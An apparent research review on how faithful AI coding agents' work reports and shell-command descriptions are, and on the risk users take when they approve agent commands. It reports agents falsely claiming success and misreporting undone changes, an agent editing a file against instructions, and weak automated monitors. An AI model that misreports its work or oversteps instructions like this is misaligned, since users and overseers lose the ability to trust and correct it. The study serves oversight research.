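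The error rates for commit messages are roughly ten times the 1.7% that Gong and colleagues reported for agents' pull requests. Part of the difference may be that coding agents use stronger models and can inspect the whole project. But Liu and colleagues' annotators read each message, while Gong and colleagues relied mainly on length, file types and task words, so the two figures don't show that agents' descriptions are ten times as reliable.

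The best single measure for detecting these errors automatically had a ROC-AUC of 0.62 for commit messages and 0.57 for review comments. Combinations of measures reached 0.75 and 0.69, but Liu and colleagues appear to have fitted and tested them on the same examples, so they would probably do less well on new ones.

Newer models also write review comments that don't match the code. In *HalluJudge*, Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5, all from 2025, review changes to private software at Atlassian. Of 143 comments, 32 (22%) were not grounded in the diff. With so few comments, the true rate could be between about 16% and 30%. In the paper's example, a comment warns of an attack through database queries, but the change contains no query and only alters how the program waits for a result.

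The best version of the detector used Gemini 3 Pro, a late-2025 model, and reached an F1 of 0.85. A simpler prompt reached 0.82 and cost about $0.009 per comment. The detector was less useful for predicting which comments developers would like. Between 67% and 72% of the comments it accepted had received a thumbs-up, compared with 66% of all the comments that developers rated.

### Reports of work that did not happen

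An agent's final report often covers things that a diff can't show, such as whether the tests passed or whether a website is running the new code. To check these claims, researchers need a record of the commands the agent ran and the results it received.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports against such records and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.2%). The reports came from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions that developers chose to make public. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that SWE-chat's sessions took place from January to April 2026 and that about 95% of the annotated responses came from Claude models.

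Yang and colleagues counted a claim as unfaithful if it contradicted the records or went beyond them, so some of these claims may have been true. One author labelled the reports and another checked the labels, but nobody labelled the reports independently a second time. The 37.2% is a share of reports, not of claims. The scores published for the team's detector imply that about 21% of the 2,356 claims in its test were unfaithful. With nearly six claims per report, about 73% of reports would have contained an unfaithful claim if the errors had been spread at random. The actual share was lower because the errors cluster, as they did in the explanations that Maharaj and colleagues checked.

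Leith found an error in 22% to 23% of responses in one project. The 37.2% is much higher, but the two studies used different definitions and different kinds of text.

To see what goes wrong, Yang and colleagues separately examined 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3%, the agent had overstated its success. Many of these reports followed real work:

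- An agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the wrong copy of the project, so the pull request the user wanted to update had not changed.
- Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that it should start normally. It hung when the user tried it.
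- A third agent reported "All clean" after a code checker's output included "No fixes applied". That line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error.
- A fourth reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the successful health check was for an older version.

A reader looking only for signs of success would have found them in all four cases. The test results and health checks were real but didn't establish what the agent claimed. This selection probably overrepresents failures that users notice, so the 69.3% may not apply to all unfaithful claims.

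Correcting a false report took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity. In the slowest tenth of cases, the activity lasted more than half an hour. Some of the recorded time went into finishing the work rather than correcting the report.

Tang and colleagues studied a larger set of 20,574 sessions and found inaccurate reports in 22.6% of the episodes where a developer objected to something the agent had done. They identified these cases from the conversations alone, without checking the projects, so they missed any false report the developer accepted. Over time, developers objected less often, but inaccurate reports made up a growing share of their objections. The growth was not statistically significant within either editor-based or command-line sessions alone, so part of it may come from increasing use of command-line agents.

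*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) includes a developer's complaint that shows how a false report can hide an unwanted change. In September 2025, the developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code without modifying any existing code. It modified a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. According to the developer, the agent then said that it had undone the change and that the diff was empty, but the change was still there. Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed 547 safety incidents of various kinds from such complaints, but complaints can't show how often agents make false reports.

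Tests with known outcomes don't depend on complaints. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used AppWorld, where agents write code to complete tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. A program checks whether the apps ended up in the right state. The agent reported success in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs in which it reported an outcome. The models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, were from 2023 and 2024. Because the figure covers only failed runs, it isn't the share of all success reports that were false.

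Newer models made the same kind of mistake in simulated customer service. Advani examined 9,876 conversations by models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both from late 2025. The agent falsely claimed success in 616 conversations, or 36% of those that failed and 6% of the total. It did so in 3% of failed telecom tasks, compared with 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, which may have exposed false claims earlier.

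Advani found that language models were poor at spotting these false claims. None of the five judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, exceeded a ROC-AUC of 0.65 on the customer-service conversations, even when given a full statement of the task. The judges were more likely to accept an outcome if the agent's messages contained confident phrases, whether or not the task had succeeded.

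Yang and colleagues had better results with GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model. When it was given the session records and asked only to find unfaithful claims in a report, it caught 59.7% of them. Their detector, FaithDetector, had the same model identify each claim and compare it with the records, guided by the types of error they had found. FaithDetector caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and about 91% of its warnings were correct. The newer model, the claim-by-claim method and the different task could all have contributed to the improvement over Advani's judges.

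In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the code had a "Load more" button instead. The simpler prompt missed this error, and FaithDetector caught it. FaithDetector was too strict in another case, where an agent reported that the command `npm install` had created `package-lock.json`. The command normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not checked that the file was there.

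## How well language models explain shell commands

Coding agents do much of their work through shell commands. A shell is a program that reads typed instructions and carries them out, and Bash is the usual one on Linux. A command begins with the name of a tool, followed by options, which adjust what the tool does, and arguments, such as the files it should work on.

Most of the studies so far used Java or Python functions, and commands differ from these in ways that affect how a model is likely to go wrong. They are short. In one widely used dataset, single-line commands average 8.5 tokens, according to Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bash-Commenter*. They also contain few descriptive names. The tool's name is often an abbreviation, such as `awk` or `dd`, and much of the meaning is in options of a single letter. Here are two harmless commands that differ by one character:

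```bash
ls -r
ls -R
```

The tool `ls` lists the files in a folder. With `-r` it lists them in reverse order, and with `-R` it also lists the contents of every folder inside that one. Spaces matter as well:

```bash
ls *.txt
ls * .txt
```

The first command lists files whose names end in ".txt". The space in the second command creates two arguments: `*`, which stands for everything in the folder, and ".txt", a file that probably doesn't exist. The command lists everything in the folder and reports that ".txt" is missing. A command that deletes files would, with the same extra space, delete everything it could.

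The shell also rewrites a command before the tool starts. It replaces `*` with the names of the files in the current folder, and a variable such as `$BACKUPS` with its current value. If that variable is unset, `ls $BACKUPS/old` looks for a folder called "old" at the top level of the disk. Symbols called redirections can send a command's output to a file, with `>` replacing the file's contents and `>>` adding to the end. The effect of a command therefore depends on the folder, files and settings in place when it runs, so an explanation based on the text alone has to describe some effects conditionally.

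Shell commands contain few programmer-chosen names, so errors where a model follows a name instead of the code should be less common than in ordinary code. However, when a command runs a script called `check_status.sh`, the model has little besides the name to go on. Another advantage of commands is that public manuals describe what most options do. The website explainshell, which doesn't use a language model, splits a command into parts and matches them to help text from 29,761 Ubuntu manual pages, according to Linux Magazine's *Explainshell*. A lookup like this can't invent an option's meaning, but the reader still has to work out what the parts do together.

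### Raconteur

Deng, Li and colleagues (2024; presented at NDSS 2025) built Raconteur, a model that explains commands to security analysts, who have to decide whether a suspicious command is an attack. It explains each part of a command, summarizes the whole, and matches the summary to a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

Raconteur's training data came from three collections of attack commands and two of ordinary code, including NL2Bash, which pairs Bash commands with English descriptions. For each command, Deng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the relevant documentation and any notes from the collection, and had it answer questions about the command. This produced about 254,000 examples, 90% of which they used to train ChatGLM2-6B, a small open model from 2023. Raconteur therefore learned to imitate GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers, although GPT-3.5-Turbo had more information when writing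 them than it would normally have when explaining a command.

Companies often have private tools that are not in any public model's training data. For these, Raconteur searches the company's documentation. A separate network turns the command and each passage of documentation into embeddings, and the system adds the closest passages to the prompt. To train this network, Deng and colleagues made random combinations of tools and options from 1,662 manual pages, so they knew which passages belonged to which command. The network distinguished related from unrelated pairs of commands and passages with an ROC-AUC of 0.981, compared with an average of 0.858 for four existing networks.

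A private tool may share its name with a public one that does something else, so during training Deng and colleagues replaced tool names with random strings in both the command and the documentation. The model then had to use the documentation instead of what it had learned about the name. This resembles the anonymized code in Shen and colleagues' experiments, except that here the model also gets a description of what the renamed tool does.

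Deng and colleagues scored the explanations mainly by how closely their wording matched reference answers. These are the ROUGE-L scores:

| Model | Ordinary commands | Attack commands | Answers checked by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.2 | 34.5 | 45.9 |
| GPT-4 | 36.2 | 30.5 | 36.9 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 32.1 | 26.9 | 34.9 |
| Raconteur | 53.1 | 58.8 | 53.3 |

Much of Raconteur's apparently large lead could be style. GPT-3.5-Turbo also wrote the reference answers, and people checked and corrected only 200 of them. A model trained on thousands of similar answers will use similar wording, which can raise its score. GPT-3.5-Turbo itself scored 46.6 when given the prompts that had produced the references, but 29.8 when the researchers varied the wording of the question.

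The order changed when Deng and colleagues asked 52 computer science students to rate explanations of 20 ordinary and 20 attack commands. Raconteur came first on attack commands for both correctness and helping readers understand the details. On ordinary commands, GPT-4 was slightly ahead on both, although it had scored far lower for wording. The students judged correctness by comparing each explanation with a reference answer, and only 27% rated their own shell skills as advanced, so they probably missed some errors. The ratings don't measure how many explanations contained a false statement.

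In a test closer to the decision an analyst has to make, Deng and colleagues gave the explanations to GPT-3.5-Turbo and had it classify the commands as malicious or harmless. It classified 81.8% of the commands correctly with Raconteur's explanations and 70.8% with GPT-4's. It missed 21% of the attack commands with Raconteur's explanations and about 40% with GPT-4's. GPT-4's explanations may have described each step correctly without mentioning that the steps together formed an attack, which Raconteur had learned to point out.

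All three of the models Raconteur competed against date from 2023 or earlier, so its lead over them is weak evidence of how it would compare with models from late 2026. Adding documentation barely changed Raconteur's score on varied questions (57.0 with it, 56.6 without). The test commands came from public collections, where a model needs documentation least, so the benefit for private tools is unknown.

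### Expert ratings of Bash explanations

Yu and colleagues provide more recent evidence, and they had experts rate the explanations. They recruited 24 professionals with more than five years of Bash experience, who did not know which model had written which explanation. The experts scored correctness and completeness from 1 to 4. These are the numbers of low scores (1 or 2) for explanations of 100 scripts, each several lines long:

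| Model | Low for correctness | Low for completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Bash-Commenter | 27 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31 | 31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 40 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 42 | 36 |

Experts gave low marks for correctness to about a third of the explanations by GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models in early 2025. Because the sample had only 100 scripts, GPT-4.1's true rate of low marks could be between about 22% and 41%. Only 28 of its explanations got full marks. These marks don't measure how many explanations contained a false statement, because an explanation with a small mistake might still score 3, and correctness included capturing the script's intent.

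Bash-Commenter is Yu and colleagues' own model, based on Llama 3.1 8B. Its lead over GPT-4.1 is small enough to be due to chance. The gap was much wider on BLEU (22.15 compared with 11.89), which is another sign that word-overlap scores exaggerate the advantage of a model trained on similar descriptions.

For single commands, the experts rated Bash-Commenter and three older specialized systems, but no general model. They gave low correctness scores to 41 of Bash-Commenter's 200 explanations (20.5%) and to between 33.5% and 45% of the older systems' explanations. A comparison with a general model would have been the most useful, because agents often ask for approval of a single command.

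Yu and colleagues also classified the main error in 100 poor explanations by Bash-Commenter:

| Main error | Single commands | Scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Left out what an option or parameter does | 38% | 18% |
| Left out other important details | 16% | 34% |
| Misunderstood the purpose | 24% | 28% |
| Invented something | 8% | 6% |
| Too general | 10% | 12% |
| Poor wording | 4% | 2% |

Over half of the errors in both groups were omissions, while inventions were rare. This is to be expected, because a single letter in a command can add a condition that the explanation must include. The exact shares are uncertain. Yu and colleagues say that all 100 explanations had low correctness scores in the expert ratings, but those ratings contain only 68 such explanations by this model, so the others must have come from somewhere else.

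GPT-4.1 made a similar omission when explaining a command that searched for files and passed their names to a second tool. The command used the options `-print0` and `-0` to keep names with spaces in one piece, but GPT-4.1 did not mention this protection. The omission is harmless in itself, but a reader who doesn't know about the protection won't notice when another command lacks it. Without these options, a file called "old notes.txt" can reach the second tool as two names, "old" and "notes.txt".

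To teach Bash-Commenter such details, Yu and colleagues used pairs of commands that differed in one small way, such as an option or quotation mark. Another model described both commands, and Bash-Commenter learned to prefer a command's own description over its near-copy's. Without this training, its ROUGE-L score on single commands fell from 57.03 to 46.93, but its score on scripts hardly changed. The experts did not rate the version without this training, so it isn't clear how much the pairs improved accuracy.

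### Deciding whether two commands are equivalent

Expert ratings are slow, but a computer can run commands. Research on the reverse task, turning a request into a Bash command, has relied on running them. A request usually has many correct answers, so researchers need a way to decide whether a model's command does the same thing as a known correct one.

Comparing the text of the two commands is an unreliable way to tell whether they do the same thing. *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for the disk usage of the current folder. Both `du -s .` and `du -d 0 -h` answer it, but they share little text. Commands can also look almost identical and do different things. For example, `ls -r` reverses the order of the listing, while `ls -R` lists subfolders as well. Comparing the printed results is better but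 can also fail. The two `du` commands, for example, report the same size in different units.

*KaliBench* (2026) avoids part of this problem by putting every command into a standard form, with options in a fixed order and one agreed spelling for each. An exact match then counts as correct. This handles differences in layout, but not commands that do the same job in different ways.

Westenfelder and colleagues instead ran both commands in identical containers, which are isolated test systems, and gave GPT-4 the request, the commands and the printed results. They tried this and other methods on 300 equivalent pairs and 300 non-equivalent pairs:

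| Method | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Word overlap between the commands (BLEU) | 69% |
| GPT-4 reads both commands | 76% |
| Run both, compare the words in the results | 82% |
| Embeddings of the commands | 85% |
| Run both, then GPT-4 compares the results | 95% |

The "95% confidence" reported for the last result is the share of correct decisions on this particular collection. The method recognized 91% of the equivalent pairs and almost never accepted a non-equivalent one. GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) recognized only 51% of the equivalent pairs when judging from the commands alone.

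The non-equivalent pairs were easy, however, because Westenfelder and colleagues matched each command with the one ten rows further down the list, which usually did an unrelated job. *Local LLMs for NL2Bash* (Jacobs, Lapon and Naessens, 2026) used more realistic wrong answers, such as deleting all the files in a folder instead of only the text files. It tested a cheaper method that runs the commands and compares embeddings of the results. A version of this method had an F1 of 0.90 in the earlier study, but only 0.735 on the harder pairs, or 0.798 after several improvements. Jacobs and colleagues did not retest the version with GPT-4, so its 95% may also be too high for commands that are nearly right.

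Testing a command by running it can also miss side effects. Earlier benchmarks checked only certain folders for changes. Jacobs and colleagues point out that a command that listed the requested files and then deleted the system's settings would have received full marks. They extended the monitoring to most of the disk and found that 18 of the 300 tasks had been scored wrongly because of undetected changes. Their version still doesn't track network activity or running processes.

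### What writing commands shows about explaining them

These studies measure how well models write commands, so they are only indirect evidence of how well models explain them. For example, GPT-4o (August 2024) wrote a correct command 74% of the time on Westenfelder and colleagues' tasks, but its error rate when explaining commands may differ from 26%.

A model writing a command has to choose the tool, which is already given when it explains a command. This choice may account for much of the difficulty of writing commands. Westenfelder and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave the first token of the correct answers, which belongs to the tool's name, a probability about 10,000 times lower than the tokens after it. Some of that gap may come from formatting, since small models often put other text before the command. But when the tool was right, the options were usually right too.

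In other respects, explaining is harder. A model writing a command can stick to options it knows well, but a model explaining one has to handle whatever options the command uses. A written command also only needs to work in the test folder, while an explanation should mention what the command would do elsewhere. Westenfelder and colleagues call translation from Bash into English equally challenging, though they did not measure it.

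In one of their tests, Llama 3.1 8B was asked to remove empty folders and wrote a command that also deleted `/dev/null`, a special file that programs use to discard output. This broke the test container. The explanation "Removes all empty folders" would match the user's request and describe most of the command, but a user who relied on it to approve the command would not expect the damage.

The translation work also raises doubts about the data used to train and score explainers. Westenfelder and colleagues checked 224 pairs of English requests and commands that earlier researchers had selected from NL2Bash. By their counts, 84 of the pairs (38%) had a faulty request, a faulty command or both. Raconteur's test set took its ordinary commands from NL2Bash, so some of the test set's English descriptions may be wrong too.

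Adding manual pages to a model's prompt can help or hurt, depending on whether the pages are relevant. Jacobs and colleagues tried this with small open models, but the search found a relevant page only 23% of the time. Relevant pages improved performance at writing commands by 3.6%, and irrelevant ones reduced it by 6.4%. A better search, like Raconteur's, might therefore help.

### Checks against manuals and real effects

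A program can also check a command against the manual. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested one that checks whether a command's syntax is valid, whether the tool exists, and whether the tool's help text lists each option. On 9,930 commands for 482 tools, it caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10% of the valid ones. It typically took less than 3 milliseconds and didn't run the command.

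Althoubi's program tests whether a command is valid by looking up its options in the tool's help text, but a valid command can still delete the wrong folder. The same lookup could help to check explanations, for example by finding every option that an explanation doesn't mention. However, it would miss some options. All the valid commands that the program rejected used real options that it had failed to find in the help text, and for about 9% of the tools it found no options at all.

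A record of what a command does when it runs would be a stronger basis for checking explanations. *Caruca* (2025) describes a system in which a language model reads a tool's manual page only to learn how to write valid commands. The system then runs the tool in a sandbox with many combinations of options and files, and traces the effects to find out what the tool does. Comparing an explanation with such a record could expose false claims and omissions, at least under the conditions tried.

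Data on explaining shell commands are scarce. *ShIOEnv* (2025) notes that several of the major public datasets mainly support translating requests into commands. A related test in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) has models predict exactly what the terminal will display after a command. These predictions can be scored automatically, but many commands print nothing when they delete or overwrite a file, so a model could predict the display perfectly without recognizing the command's most important effect.

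No published study seems to have had a model released in 2026 explain single commands and then checked the explanations against manuals or recorded effects. Explaining single commands is the task closest to what a model would do at an agent's approval prompt, where at least one agent, Claude Code, can already explain a command on request, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet received low scores for about a third of their script explanations. Current models would probably do better, especially on single commands, which are shorter. GPT-5.2's improvement over GPT-4 in Khatib and colleagues' experiment suggests that newer models notice small details more often, but that experiment used Python programs and doesn't show how often a current model would overlook a one-letter option.

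Researchers could measure this by repeating the experiment with Yu and colleagues' pairs of nearly identical commands. An explanation that said only "lists the files in the folder" would fail, because it fits both `ls -r` and `ls -R`.

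## What the error rates mean for a command about to run

Before a coding agent runs a command, it often shows its user a short description and asks for approval. The risk of approving a command depends on how often harmful commands come with harmless-sounding descriptions. The error rates in the earlier studies don't measure this, and nobody appears to have measured it for the commands that agents propose.

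### Descriptions and explanations in approval prompts

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows a typical prompt with the description "Run the test suite", then the command `npm test`, then a question about whether to proceed. The user can approve the command once, approve it and similar commands from then on, let an automatic reviewer handle approvals, or refuse.

The agent's model presumably writes the description along with the command, as it does in the open-source agent Crush. Hoxha's *chore*, a one-line change to Crush's code, instructed the model to give every command a description, preferably under about 30 characters. "Run tests on a clean tree" fits that limit. "Test, then delete stashed work" barely fits, and it would have warned the developer about the `git stash drop` command discussed earlier. A description that short has room for roughly one effect, so whether it warns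 the developer depends largely on which effect the model includes.

Some agents have also offered longer explanations on request. In April 2025, OpenAI's Codex gained an "Explain this command" option, which sent the command to the same model that ran the agent. Moon (2025), in *Shell Command Explanation Option*, presented this as a way to keep the explanations consistent in quality and style. The option was part of the original TypeScript version of Codex, which OpenAI later rewrote in Rust, and it appears to be gone. The newer version's approval request includes the command, the folder and an optional reason, according to OpenOxide's *Approval Flow*, but apparently no explanation.

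OpenAI's developers also tried a more ambitious experimental feature, described in *Added model summary and risk assessment for commands that violate sandbox policy*. When the sandbox blocked a command, Codex sent it back to the model, which had to return a description of up to 500 characters, a risk level (low, medium or high) and any risk categories that applied, such as data deletion or network access. This happened in a new conversation so that the agent's earlier conversation couldn't influence the answer. If no answer came within five seconds, the user got the ordinary prompt. The developers later deleted the feature, and the only reason they gave, in *Removed experimental "command risk assessment" feature*, was its "lukewarm reception during internal testing".

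Claude Code also removed its built-in command explanations. Until version 2.1.257, pressing Ctrl+E at the prompt showed a model-generated explanation of the command, according to Anthropic's list of keyboard shortcuts. *Claude Code v2.1.252 to v2.1.258 Key Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) dates that version to 1 September 2026 and lists the removal among its changes. A user who wants an explanation now has to ask for one separately.

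Some users want commands explained before they approve them. In *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, a 2026 post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user asked for a breakdown of each program, option and step, because chained commands and unfamiliar tools were hard to judge. Someone who appeared to be on Cursor's staff replied that the prompt showed only why the agent had paused, not what the command did, and suggested pasting the command into a separate chat.

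Nothing in these notices suggests that the explanations were removed because they were inaccurate. Without them, users of these agents in late 2026 mostly see either a few words from the model or just the command.

### Why published error rates do not transfer

Most published error rates are for paragraph-length explanations of Java or Python functions, written by models from 2022 to 2025. When a 2026 model describes a command in a few words, it makes far fewer claims that could be false, but it has to leave out much more.

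Most errors also wouldn't affect the decision to approve a command. If a description of `npm test` names the wrong testing tool, a user who believes it loses nothing by approving. Counting false statements overstates the danger in such cases. But most studies didn't count omissions, so their error rates understate the danger when a description is true but doesn't mention that the command deletes something.

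According to Anthropic, Claude Code runs many commands that only read information, such as `ls` and `grep`, without asking. The commands it asks the user to approve are therefore more likely to change something than its commands overall.

Even if a researcher tested the right model on the right commands and counted only misleading descriptions, the average error rate would still be a poor measure of the risk of approving a command, because most of the commands tested would be harmless.

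### The risk after a reassuring description

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% of the commands at the prompt are harmful, and that 98% of the harmless ones have a harmless-sounding description. (The other 2% come with a needless warning.) Let q be the share of harmful commands that sound harmless. Bayes' rule then gives the risk that a harmless-sounding command is harmful:

risk = (0.01 × q) ÷ (0.01 × q + 0.99 × 0.98)

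These are the results for 10,000 commands, with a low and a high value of q:

| | q = 20% | q = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, sounds harmless | 20 | 90 |
| Harmful, description warns | 80 | 10 |
| Harmless, sounds harmless | 9,702 | 9,702 |
| Harmless, description warns | 198 | 198 |
| Descriptions that give the right impression | 97.8% | 97.1% |
| Risk after a reassuring description | 0.21% | 0.92% |
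| Risk after a warning | 29% | 4.8% |

A reassuring description cuts the risk from 1% to about 0.2% when q is 20%, but hardly changes it when q is 90%. Yet the descriptions are almost equally accurate overall, at 97.8% and 97.1%. A study that reported only an overall error rate could easily miss the difference, even though the second model fails to flag about 4.5 times as many harmful commands.

The 1% is a guess, but the comparison doesn't depend much on it, because a reassuring description multiplies the odds of harm by q ÷ 0.98, whatever they were before. If one command in a thousand were harmful, the risk after a reassuring description would be about 0.02% or 0.09%.

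Small risks add up because people approve many commands. If the risks are independent, someone who approves 100 commands with reassuring descriptions would have a 19% chance of running at least one harmful command in the first case and a 60% chance in the second.

The difference can also change whether a user should check a command before approving it. Suppose that a proper check takes one minute and always finds any problem, and that the damage from a harmful command takes five hours to repair. A user who relies on the description instead of checking would spend an average of 0.6 minutes per command on repairs in the first case, so skipping the check would save time. In the second case the average would be 2.8 minutes, so checking would be faster.

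### The same mistake in the command and its description

An agent's descriptions of its own commands are probably closer to the second case than you would expect from its general ability to read code. Suppose an agent confuses `git stash drop` with `git stash pop`, writes a command that ends in `drop`, and describes it as "Run tests, then restore changes". The description correctly reports what the agent intended but not what the command does, because the same confusion caused both errors.

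An agent's caution makes this pattern stronger, because the agent filters out the dangers it recognizes before the user sees anything. Imagine 1,000 occasions on which an agent might propose a harmful command:

1. The agent recognizes the harm in 800 cases. It drops 720 of these commands and proposes the other 80, perhaps because it thinks the task requires them.
2. It doesn't recognize the harm in the remaining 200 cases, so it proposes all of them.
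3. The user therefore sees 280 harmful commands. If the agent warns about 64 of the 80 and none of the 200, then 216 of the 280, or 77%, sound harmless.

Although this agent recognizes 80% of harmful commands, which resembles the first case in the table, its descriptions warn about only 23% of the harmful commands that reach the user. The risk after a reassuring description is about 0.8%. A separate reader with the same ability, whose mistakes were unrelated to the agent's, would miss 20% of those 280 harmful commands.

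The argument assumes that most harmful proposals come from misunderstandings. If they mostly came from step 1, where the agent knows the effect and considers it acceptable, its descriptions could be much more informative. Nobody seems to have published what proportion comes from each source.

Some evidence from earlier sections fits the argument. In Advani's customer-service tests of models from late 2025, 6% of all conversations contained a false claim of success, but 36% of the failed ones did. A reader relying on the 6% would have greatly underestimated how often the agents reported failures as successes. The deletion of `/dev/null` in Westenfelder and colleagues' test is probably another example, since the model presumably didn't predict the damage.

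Other evidence suggests that a model often has the right information but doesn't report it. The agents in Xu and colleagues' 2026 study could correctly answer many questions about their work that their reports left unanswered. In Guzmán Lorenzo's case study, Claude Opus 4.6 usually described an operation correctly in its comments or prose while keeping false names in the code. In cases like these, the model doesn't make the same mistake in both the code and the description, and a direct question could reveal what the description leaves out.

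Models checking the work of related models give mixed results too. Claude nearly always gave its own summaries the top rating in Robinson and Kummerfeld's 2025 study, but no one checked whether the summaries deserved it. In Leith's 2026 study, a Claude Sonnet judge and a GPT-5.6 Sol judge seem to have found similar error rates in the statements of a Claude Sonnet agent. If Claude models shared a strong blind spot, the Claude judge should have found clearly fewer errors. But both judges could check the statements against test results and session records, which a model describing a command before it runs doesn't have.

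The lowest comparable figure comes from a model reading code it had not written. GPT-5.2 (December 2025) failed to reveal 14.7% of the changes in Khatib and colleagues' short Python programs. That is below the 20% in the first case and well below Advani's 36%, as one would expect if a fresh reading is better than an agent's own account. But small edits to Python programs and failed customer-service tasks are too different for this comparison to test that idea.

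A proper test would start with harmful commands that agents had proposed by mistake. The original agent, a new copy of the same model and a model from another company would each describe every command. If the new copy did better than the original agent, something in the agent's conversation probably caused its mistakes. If both failed but the other company's model succeeded, the cause would more likely be a gap in what the agent's model had learned. OpenAI's risk assessment used the same model in a new conversation, so it could have helped with the first problem but not the second.

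### What the agent knows that others don't

A reader that starts afresh also lacks context that the agent has. The agent may have written `./cleanup.sh` a minute ago, or read the settings that determine what `npm test` runs, while a reader with only the command has to guess. The agent also has the user's request. OpenAI's risk assessment gave the model the operating system, the folder, the sandbox's limits, the command and any error message, but not that request. The model could warn that a command deleted a folder, but it had no information about whether the user wanted the folder deleted.

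Models may also have access to their own reasons that outsiders lack. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with yes-or-no questions about health, business and ethics. In one task, a model read a short profile of a patient, decided whether the patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted the first model's answer about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

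Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the second model were right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain would be 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gain was between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones.

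But in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. The figure was 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7% for GPT-5.2. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

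This is good evidence that self-explanations contain real information about how a model makes decisions. But a person approving a command needs an explanation that is faithful to the code, not just to the model. An agent that wrongly believes `git stash drop` restores a developer's work might explain that it always restores the work after testing. That explanation would predict the agent's behaviour very well, because it would run `drop` after every test, but the developer would lose the work each time.

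An accurate description of what the agent intended can still help expose a mistake, if somebody compares it with the command. A person or program that knows Git can see that "Restore changes" contradicts `git stash drop`. Without the description, the checker would have had to work out the intention from the task.

### Whether the person notices

A misleading description does no damage if the user notices that it's wrong. Nobody appears to have measured how often people catch false descriptions when approval prompts show them a mix of true and false ones, and the evidence from related tasks isn't encouraging.

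The closest evidence on how often people catch such errors comes from the control in Korn and colleagues' 2026 study. PhD students rejected only 26.2% of the requirements that GPT-5.4-mini was meant to write without clear evidence in the code. Some of those requirements may have been true, so the real detection rate may have been higher. But the students had time and an AI assistant to help them, while someone at an approval prompt usually wants to get on with the task.

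Checking takes skill as well as time. In the experiment that Le, Nguyen and Nguyen drew on, computer science students correctly predicted the output of short functions less than half the time. Even Maharaj and colleagues' experienced annotators often needed half an hour to check one explanation. A command is much shorter than the explanations they checked, but what it does can depend on a single letter or on a script that isn't shown.

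Tang and colleagues found that developers object to false reports, but many of those objections came after developers could see from the result that something was wrong. A user at an approval prompt has no result to look at yet.

If users caught half of the misleading descriptions, the 0.92% in the second case would fall to about 0.46%. But they probably wouldn't catch the same share for every kind of command. The Cursor user who asked for an explanation button was comfortable approving familiar commands but struggled with chained commands and unfamiliar tools. People depend most on a description when they can't read the command, which is also when they are least able to notice that the description is wrong.

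Experience with approval prompts could make this worse. If 99% of commands are harmless, someone who approves everything without reading is right 99 times out of 100. Careful reading would help only with the one harmful command, so it rarely seems useful. Claude Code's prompt also shows the description before the command, so a user who has just read "Run the test suite" may read the command expecting it to run tests.

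### Which mistakes each remedy catches

An approval can go wrong in several ways without anyone intending harm:

- Misread command: the agent thinks `git stash drop` restores the developer's changes.
- Omitted effect: the agent knows that the command deletes the changes but describes it as "Run tests on a clean tree".
- Hidden effect: `npm test` runs a script that empties a database, and the agent hasn't read the script.
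- Local conditions: `rm -rf $BUILD/*` is meant to empty a build folder. If the variable `BUILD` has no value, the command tries to delete everything on the disk.
- Misread request: the command does exactly what the description says, but the user wanted something else.

Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025), in *NaSh*, give the example "Delete all log files in the /logs directory", a request that can easily lead to the last mistake. It doesn't specify whether to include subfolders, whether hidden files such as `.system.log` count, or how to recognize a log file. An agent has to decide each of these to write the command. If it then describes the command as "Delete all log files", it repeats the user's words and hides the choices it made.

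The remedies below differ mainly in which of these mistakes they can catch. The entries are judgements based on how each remedy works, since no study has compared the remedies on the same commands.

| Mistake | Showing the command | A second model | Claims about effects | A sandbox run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread command | If the user knows the tool | Often | If a program checks them | Yes |
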